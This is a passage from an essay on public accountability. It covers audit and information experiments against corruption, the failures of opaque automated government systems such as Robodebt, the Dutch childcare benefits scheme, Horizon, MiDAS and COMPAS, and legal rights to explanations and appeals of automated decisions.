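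*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, used the early rounds of audits to compare mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Voters punished mayors the auditors had found to be corrupt, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. Because a lottery decided which towns were audited and when, the result is unlikely to reflect earlier differences between them.

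*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time, and found 8% less corruption in the former. Olken found a larger reduction, about 30% of the original level, but the two are not really comparable. The Brazilian municipalities all faced the same chance of being picked in the next audit lottery, so the 8% measures only the effect of what mayors learned from being audited. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours' audits, since one more audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media.

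A previous audit also made legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model to separate the possible reasons for the fall in corruption, and attributed 72% of the fall to fear of legal costs, much more than to fear of losing votes. In their simulations, raising legal costs by 10% would reduce corruption by 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how mayors think, but they are what one would expect if the auditors could recognise theft, since *p* and *F* are then both useful.

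The researchers tested whether experienced mayors had merely learned to hide their corruption and found no support for this. There is also more direct evidence that the threat matters. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Avis and colleagues report that another team found the announcement reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

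However, Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the same audits did little to reduce corruption among the bureaucrats who worked under the mayors, even where the mayor lost office. The only short-run improvement was in management practices in the most corrupt municipalities, and it lasted four years. Brazilian law allows severe penalties for bureaucrats, but removing a mayor may have little effect on the staff who handle the contracts and stay on after he leaves.

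### Telling voters and patients

Charities and aid agencies often give people facts about those who govern or serve them, which is cheaper than an audit system. This should work if ignorance is what prevents people from controlling officials.

Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, planned seven trials of voter information campaigns in six countries. They agreed in advance how to analyse the trials and to publish the results whatever they were. Six trials went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda (which had two). In the two months before an election, the researchers sent randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video that compared the incumbent's record with those of other politicians. The topics included municipal accounts that auditors had rejected and how often a legislator took part in debates.

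Voters had a great deal to learn, since their beliefs about their politicians had almost no relation to the facts (a correlation of about 0.05). Yet good news about an incumbent raised support by 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. With about 24,000 observations, the trials would probably have detected a change in 5 votes out of every 100. The campaigns clearly did not transform anyone's prospects, but the trials could have missed a smaller effect, and small effects sometimes decide elections.

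Voters punished corrupt mayors in Ferraz and Finan's study but did not react to much the same kind of information in the Brazilian trial. One possible reason is that the design shared by all the trials gave the information privately. A voter who hears about a scandal on the radio knows that her neighbours have heard it too and that the mayor's opponents will keep repeating it, while a voter who gets a leaflet may suspect that she is the only person who knows. Some of the research teams also tried public delivery, for example with loudspeakers in Mexico and video screenings in Uganda, but the figures above cover only the information given privately. Other possible reasons include voters having already decided or not trusting a message from strangers.

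The most striking early success came from clinics in Uganda, as did the most disappointing attempt to repeat it. In *Power to the People* (2006, final version 2009), Björkman and Svensson tested report cards on rural health services. The project collected information from patients and clinic records on problems such as absent staff and missing medicines, presented it to the community, and helped patients and staff agree on improvements. It covered only 50 health centres, but a year later the researchers reported that patients were monitoring staff more closely, more people were using the clinics, and fewer young children were dying. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, the results seemed to strongly support giving citizens such information.

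Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, studied a similar programme in 376 Ugandan health centres, using surveys of more than 14,000 households. The quality of treatment improved modestly and patients were somewhat more satisfied, but the researchers found no effect on how many people used the clinics or on child deaths. They also found no evidence that patients monitored or sanctioned health workers more than before, which was the main way the programme was meant to work. The improvement in treatment presumably had another cause. A brief by Innovations for Poverty Action, where Parkerson worked, suggests that information combined with increased oversight can slightly change how staff behave.

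The second trial deserves more weight because it was much larger, but it does not show that the first was wrong. Raffler and colleagues stress that the effect of such programmes depends on how healthy people are to begin with. Uganda had reduced child mortality between the trials, which left fewer deaths that a better clinic could easily prevent. This would explain why the programme saved fewer lives, but not why patients put no more pressure on staff. Patients had the report card, but they did not employ the staff and could not dismiss a nurse who failed to turn up.

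Information without a sanction therefore has a poor record in these trials, but punishment is not all that matters. Olken's auditors read their findings to the villagers who would later vote on the village head, and the Brazilian reports helped prosecutors as well as voters. Information that is useless to people who can't act on it can be very useful to someone who can bring a case.

These experiments also concerned wrongs that an expert could recognise. An engineer who digs a hole in a road can measure the gravel, and an accountant knows that a firm with no office and no staff probably did not build the school. In the formula, *q* was well above zero for these experts. An auditor of a benefits program may know as much about benefits as the engineer knows about roads, but she can't check a payment if she can't see the rule that produced it. The agency may be unable to tell her the rule because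 a contractor wrote it.

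## What happened when agencies governed people through systems that outsiders could not inspect?

Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and Michigan have demanded money from people who often did not owe it, using rules or software that outsiders could not check. The agencies took between two and twenty years to relent. In a fifth case, a Wisconsin court let judges keep using a secret program when sentencing offenders.

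### Robodebt

Australians on income support declare their earnings every fortnight, and the law sets each payment by that fortnight's earnings, but employers may report only a yearly total to the tax office. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began trials of a scheme that journalists called Robodebt, and it extended the scheme nationally in September 2016. A program compared people's declared earnings with their employers' totals, and the department asked them to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then charged them for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit they had received.

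Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The program would average her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit were A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are invented), the program would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It would give her a debt of A$5,850, although she owed nothing, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

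A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. According to its overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, a total that appears to include the refunds. Estimates of how many people the scheme affected are higher, from more than 440,000 in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* to more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

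Officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began, but neither the cabinet nor the recipients were properly informed. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of calculating payments would stay the same. Recipients knew even less, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation and officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the first letters.

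Public debate then failed to correct the scheme. By January 2017 the press was reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the averaging error to the minister. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but the department gave him a new legal opinion supporting averaging, and he saw the 2014 warning only after pressing for it. In his report, which department staff helped to shape, he avoided the question of legality and found the debts accurate on the available information. Ministers then cited the report against their critics. Members of an appeals tribunal also ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

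Two women took the department to the Federal Court in 2019 with the help of lawyers from Victoria's legal aid service. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero in the hope of ending her case. It also asked the government's chief legal adviser about averaging, and his answer led it to concede the second case that November, after it had used the method for more than four years.

Compensation has taken longer. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the first class-action settlement provided A$112 million in interest, including legal costs. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The lawyers expect fixed payments to start in October 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according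 to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office helps parents pay for childcare. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in documents incorrectly or paid too little of the cost themselves, and regarded dual nationality as suspicious, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). A program that learned from past cases also gave applications risk scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who checked the high-scoring applications could not see why the scores were high. A small mistake could force a family to repay everything they had received. In one case described in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), fines raised a couple's debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities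 took their two daughters into care.

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Parents lost their childcare benefits without learning why. Sources disagree on how many children were taken from their families. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gives more than 1,600, while the article about the couple gives 3,104. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it did not become public until 2020.

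Parents lacked information, but I would be wrong to blame secrecy for the repayment rule.

 

Debate was the first safeguard to fail for the repayment rule, since judges and members of parliament already knew about the rule. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concludes that the administrative courts knew of the policy's devastating results but ignored them. Members of parliament had passed the flawed laws and pressed for toughness on fraud.

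The highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019. By then, a lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament had spent years getting documents out of the tax office. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one.

### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who managed most of these branches, had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed. The Post Office could also prosecute them itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for shortfalls. At least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves as a result, according to Scottish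 Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

Unlike many benefit claimants, a subpostmaster could see at once that something was wrong, because the cash in the till did not match the screen, but she could not find out why. Fujitsu held the error records, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found that senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that an engineer who gave evidence for it had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, but the people convicted in its prosecutions did not see this advice until 2020. Here too, the first failure was a lack of information. Many subpostmasters also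 believed they were the only ones in trouble, because the helpline had told them so.

The wrongful convictions of subpostmasters took twenty years to correct. *Computer Weekly* published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and one former subpostmaster, Alan Bates, organised a campaign that grew into a lawsuit by 555 people. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous.

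Establishing who knew what required a further inquiry, which involved 226 days of hearings and nearly 2.3 million pages of disclosed documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes the finding that a significant percentage of the postmasters who had died since the inquiry began had never received full redress.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023). The system checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, sometimes after averaging a person's pay over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount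 in dispute.

Michigan admitted that 93% of the fraud findings that no person had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of its roughly 50,000 total fraud findings were false. At a 93% error rate, an official who checked 20 of the unreviewed findings by hand would have found about 19 mistakes on average, so the agency could have discovered the problem in days. Many of the accused could not contest the accusation before they lost money, because they first heard of it when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

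The agency stopped the automatic decisions in less than two years, soon after the first lawsuits, but damages took much longer. Three men sued in 2015, and the state fought them for seven years before it agreed to pay, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022). The court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, counts only about 3,000 plaintiffs, although the agency had first estimated that the automatic decisions affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). One reason for the gap is that the state's supreme court had ruled in 2019 that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of losing their money. Others could get refunds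 after a separate federal lawsuit, but not these damages.

### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the program, but the developer kept secret how the program weighed them.

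In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge had not violated Eric Loomis's right to due process by considering his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court said judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have independent reasons for a sentence. It also required reports containing scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the program classified minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself did not understand how COMPAS worked.

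The first failure was a lack of information, and the court then allowed it to continue. A warning that a score may be unreliable does little to help a judge who cannot tell how far off it is or in which direction. Nobody can say how many people the program harmed, either. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without it, and, as in Lazar's example of the jailed defendant, nobody learns what a prisoner would have done outside. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so nobody forced a correction.

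### Who has to prove what?

Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by checking files and, if necessary, asking employers. The automated scheme was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. It aimed to review 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken officials 43 years at the old rate. The department could work faster because it had stopped trying to prove the debts and expected recipients to disprove them. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told recipients to keep them for only six months.

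In the 2015 trials, about 40% of people made contact. If the department treats silence as proof, the other 60 in every 100 get a debt whether or not they owe anything. Otherwise, it has to make 60 enquiries. The burden of proof matters more as a system's reach grows, because software can make an accusation with almost no effort, while answering one still takes each person hours or days.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer was working, but Parliament repealed it just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. A subpostmaster then needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, held that evidence. The presumption is still sensible for most bank statements, since a bank should not have to call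 an engineer every time a customer disputes a payment.

The civil courts could be as hard on subpostmasters as the criminal courts. In 2007 the High Court held that Lee Castleton had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not afford a lawyer, lost, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay the Post Office about £321,000 in costs over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on a computer should first disclose its known faults. This would require little work from a bank and would have helped Castleton a great deal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly.

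Putting the whole burden of proof on the stronger side has costs too. When the Dutch government compensated parents, it decided to believe those who said they had never received a letter warning that their benefits would stop. Officials had records of such letters, but politicians blocked their use. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said it could not know the number without reassessing every file.

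These mistakes were much less cruel than the originals, and the government could have avoided many of them by checking its own records and letting parents challenge those records, without making parents prove anything. The party that holds a record should have to produce it, and a person's failure to answer a letter should not count as evidence against her.

### What broke the deadlock?

| System | What failed first | Years until the agency gave way | What forced it |
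|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Information | About 4 | Two test cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Debate, on the repayment rule | About 15 | Journalists, members of parliament, a lawyer and the ombudsman |
| Horizon | Information | About 20 | A pooled lawsuit by 555 people |
| MiDAS | Information | About 2 | Lawsuits |
| COMPAS in *Loomis* | Information | Has not given way | Nothing |

Winning an individual case did little for anyone else if the agency could correct that case and keep the rule. The Australian test cases worked because they forced the government to get advice on the averaging method itself. The pooled lawsuit over Horizon had a similar effect, because the Post Office could not dispose of 555 claims by cancelling one shortfall. But legal and funding costs took most of the £57.75 million settlement, leaving the claimants with roughly £20,000 each before later government schemes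 paid them more.

In Australia, complaints about Robodebt were widely publicized and served as a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but ministers attacked the complainants and kept the scheme for almost three more years. Dutch journalists had more effect because members of parliament used their stories to demand documents. Insiders helped mainly by giving evidence to outsiders. Colleen Taylor, an official, raised concerns about Robodebt in 2017 that her department did not act on, but she later testified to the Royal Commission. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that staff could change branch accounts remotely, and then gave evidence for the subpostmasters.

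The power to compel evidence made a large difference. The Ombudsman had depended heavily on the department's explanations, while the Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses. The commission existed only because the opposition promised an inquiry and won the 2022 election. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman and that the tribunal publish its important rulings. It also proposed clear routes to review and a body to audit automated decisions.

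Sanctions on individuals were weak even after the facts came out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). It found serious corrupt conduct by two former public servants, cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but most of this was debts it refunded or cancelled and had no right to collect, and taxpayers bore the rest. An official deciding whether to defend a similar scheme would have more reason to fear embarrassment than punishment.

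### Cases that nobody discovered

All of these cases came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. They leave out mistakes that agencies caught and fixed early, which makes ordinary checks look worse than they are, but they also leave out wrongs that nobody has discovered, which makes the checks look better. There is no good way to tell which omission matters more. The comparison of remedies is also uncertain, because lawsuits, press reports and political pressure often occurred together.

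The systems were also fairly simple. Anyone with a calculator and their own payslips could show what was wrong with income averaging. Horizon was more complicated, but engineers could trace its bugs, and a judge could follow their explanation. The Dutch risk program was harder to follow, but much of the damage came from a repayment rule that people had written. These failures came from opacity, and they could be corrected once somebody obtained the documents.

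People also decided to defend these systems, and an inquiry could question those people under oath. When the Robodebt commissioner asked a government lawyer whether officials simply left unfavourable legal advice in draft, she answered yes.

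## What do people need in order to contest a decision?

Old payslips could disprove a debt raised by Robodebt, but a prediction is harder to refute. If software rates a mother as likely to harm her son, no document can prove that she won't. She can only challenge how the software reached the rating or whether anyone should be using it. The explanation she gets determines which of these arguments she can make.

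### One family, three explanations

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when somebody reports that a child may be in danger. The tool turns records from mental health services, homelessness programmes, courts, jails and other public bodies into a risk score. A staff member uses both the score and her own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk uses the tool to show how different explanations change who has power over whom.

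Suppose a teacher reports that a boy often arrives at school hungry, and the county's model gives his family a score of 17 out of 20. The county could tell his mother that the score would have been 12 if she had not attended a public mental health clinic. This is a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that identifies what would have changed the result. It is short, and the county can give it without revealing how the model works.

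The county could instead tell her how the model weighed its inputs. Earlier reports about the family might have added five points, and the father's time in jail three. Nobody can read these figures directly off a complicated model, so experts often build a simpler model that imitates it and explain that one. The explanation is accurate only to the extent that the simpler model matches the original.

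Or the county could give what Pamuk calls a system-level justification, explaining why it set up the system to pursue this aim despite the burden on these families. The records contain no direct measure of harm, so the developers trained the tool to predict whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years. Officials would have to defend that choice. They would also have to defend using public records, which may contain a great deal about a mother who attends a county clinic and nothing about one who pays a private psychiatrist. And they would have to say how many families they are willing to investigate needlessly to find one child in danger.

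### Who gains from each explanation?

A counterfactual gives the mother a way to get what she wants, but Pamuk argues that it also gives the state more power over her. If she might lose her son, she can hardly refuse advice to have treatment, stop drinking or move house, even if it makes no sense to her. Several changes might lower the score, and whoever chooses which one to mention steers her life. In the invented case, she would learn to stay away from the clinic, which could leave her son worse off. Pamuk also argues that people who comply make the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the model harder to reform.

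This objection is strongest against statistical predictions and weaker against decisions that apply a fixed rule. A claimant who learns that she would have been paid if she had sent in October's payslip can send it, or point out that she already has. She depends on the office only as anyone subject to a rule depends on whoever applies it.

Publishing the weights makes people depend on experts instead, and Pamuk's evidence for this is Allegheny County. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe its staff. Experts then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the tool, and the political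 scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that it discriminated against the poor. A parent cannot settle this dispute, and experts have to decide what counts as bias before they can measure it, a decision that is partly political. Still, the county's openness gave them much more evidence to argue about.

Pamuk thinks only a justification of the whole system lets the public contest it. Her best example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to award A-level grades, on which university places depend, when exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, and nearly 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, with good students at large state schools losing most. A counterfactual would have been useless to a student who could not change her school's history. But once people understood that the regulator was trying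 to prevent grade inflation by keeping results close to past ones, they could see why the algorithm had marked her down. Students protested, the government abandoned the grades within days, and the head of the regulator resigned. Pamuk points out that the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. It therefore met the conditions she attributes to Lazar, whose publicity requirement is one source of the demand for explanations, but the public still rejected it as unfair.

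The example is more complicated than Pamuk suggests. The regulator published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, and it still took experts, both journalists and statisticians, to explain that small classes, which are common in private schools, had done better under its rules. The students were also unusually well placed to protest. They all got their grades on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and had parents who could vote.

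Families under investigation for neglect have none of these advantages. A majority that heard an honest justification of the Allegheny tool might well approve of investigating more poor families if it saved some children. Pamuk's other example, the American "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, is an even harder case. The State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Officials did not show the students any evidence. A public justification would have helped people argue about what counted as support for terrorism, but the students could not vote, and some voters would have liked the policy more once they understood it, so an unpopular minority needs protection that does not depend on persuading the majority.

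### An individual right

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that institutions owe explanations to individuals who cannot avoid dealing with them. She bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to the people who decide, plan around their rules, and get their mistakes corrected.

One of Vredenburgh's cases is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal employment regulator that the tests discriminated against people like his son. Vredenburgh thinks most applicants without such a father would have done nothing with the same information. A bad score suggests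 that something may be wrong, but a person can't argue that the score is irrelevant without also knowing why the employer thinks it is relevant.

Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to describe their rules in general terms and say why those rules are appropriate. They should also explain what tends to produce the outcome the rule is meant to identify, so that people can plan. This is better than a counterfactual about the model because the mother in Allegheny would learn what tends to keep children safe, which may be quite different from what lowers her score.

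*No right to an explanation* argues that people usually have no such right, even when the explanation would be of a specific bureaucratic decision. A simple explanation may be too crude to reveal a mistake, while a detailed one may be expensive to prepare and impossible to follow. Vredenburgh, who defends the right, responds that people should have free help from experts and advocates, a role welfare caseworkers sometimes fill. When Indiana automated welfare applications, people got notices that said only "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. She would rule out any procedure that imposed serious harms or withheld entitlements without giving people a chance to understand how to comply with it.

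Vredenburgh and Pamuk start from different positions, but the free expert brings Vredenburgh closer to Pamuk. An adviser who hears from a hundred people like Behm can notice a pattern that none of them could see, so the individual right works partly by combining cases. Both accept that people will need experts, though the experts Pamuk fears often work for the companies that build the systems, while Vredenburgh's work for the people subject to them.

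### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

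A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract established what that phrase means. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment, the agency sued, and in October 2019 a court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency still gave her nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough, even though the information she had received suggested that her credit was good.

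CK went back to court, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The company also cannot refuse to explain because the process is complex. If it says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

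The ruling on trade secrets would have helped Eric Loomis to challenge his COMPAS score. But the Court also said it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed her result. That is a counterfactual, the form of explanation Pamuk trusts least. The ruling also does not require a credit agency to defend its choice of factors. An expert in Vienna had thought CK should also get a list of scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. If such a list contains other people's data, the regulator or court must decide whether she can have it. By the time of the ruling, CK had waited more than five years since winning in 2019, which very few people would do over €10 a month.

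The Allegheny family might not have this right even if they lived in Europe, because a member of staff makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A child-protection office could reply that its staff use their own judgement.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It entitles anyone who suffers a significant adverse effect to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits but does not name child protection.

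It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with certain exceptions that do not include Article 86. However, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027, so an agency could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by that date will come under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes them to delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement.

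The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. So even if Article 86 already applies, people may not know there is anything to ask about.

### Appeals by the million

Social media platforms make far more contestable decisions than any court or benefits office. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give users reasons for removing or restricting their posts. Larger platforms must also offer a free internal appeal and cannot leave the decision to software alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body.

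The researchers Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms in the first 100 days of a public database that opened in September 2023, or about 3.5 million a day. European Commission figures suggest that users have since challenged tens of millions of decisions a year, and that the platforms reversed roughly a third of those. But out-of-court bodies handled only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, when the eight platforms would have made more than 600 million decisions at the 2023 rate. These bodies overturned about half of the decisions in the cases they closed.

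The one-third reversal rate on appeal can't be applied to all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many spammers presumably don't bother. The out-of-court figures are even harder to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the largest out-of-court bodies, overturned more than three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 decisions in its first report, but this included cases the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the post. Its rulings are also not binding, so a platform can lose and leave the post down.

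Internal appeals have clearly helped a very large number of people, but reversing one decision does not change the rule behind it. Suppose a faulty filter wrongly removes 100,000 posts in a month. If users appeal 4% of the removals and win 90% of those appeals, the platform restores 3,600 posts and leaves 96,400 down, and the filter makes the same errors the next month.

The first 20 appeals would have been enough to expose the fault. If a third of appeals normally succeed, about seven of the 20 should have succeeded, but with this filter 18 would, which would almost never happen by chance. To notice this, somebody only has to group the appeals by filter, which is easy for the platform but impossible for users who see only their own cases.

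A single appeal can also change a rule if the body hearing the appeal insists on examining the rule. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the company's rules allowed them in posts raising awareness of cancer. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review such decisions. The company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, a tactic also used in Robodebt. The Board ruled anyway and recommended that the company improve its software. The company later reported that, because of the change, thousands of posts had gone to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically. The Board chooses its cases and takes very few, so most faulty rules will never reach it.

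### Complaining together

People who complain through an organisation do not have to rely on the platform to count their appeals. The Digital Services Act lets users ask a non-profit body to complain for them and requires platforms to give such complaints priority. The GDPR also lets people appoint a non-profit body to act for them.

British consumer law goes further by letting certain organisations make a "super-complaint" about a whole market. The regulator has to answer it. In 2005 Citizens Advice, a charity that advises people on debt and other problems, made one about insurance that banks sold with loans. Banks often sold it to people who could never claim on it, and the charity's advisers had seen this in case after case. The financial regulator later told banks to look for the causes behind repeated complaints and to consider contacting affected customers who had not complained. The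 banks challenged this in court and lost in 2011, and lenders eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation.

The super-complaint started the process, but much of the result came from the requirement to look for causes. A similar duty would suit a benefits office. Once enough appeals against a rule had succeeded, the office could be required to re-examine every case decided under that rule. The office would look for the mistakes, so a claimant who had never suspected one could still get her money. It would need supervision, because it could avoid the duty by classifying appeals so that no rule ever reached the threshold.

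European consumer groups can also bring collective court actions, and the AI Act has added breaches of its rules to the list of possible grounds. But those actions can only be brought against traders, so they might help people a credit agency has scored unfairly, but not a family a child-protection office has flagged. Even where the law allows collective complaints, an organisation with limited money will choose common, winnable grievances over unusual ones.

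### An assistant for the citizen

In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Marwala thinks that when a system makes millions of decisions a day, ordinary ways of contesting them become "largely illusory". He proposes giving people access to AI that can scrutinise the AI that decides about them. Vredenburgh also allows for this, but she would keep human advisers for appeals and thinks the case for them is strongest where a decision imposes a harm.

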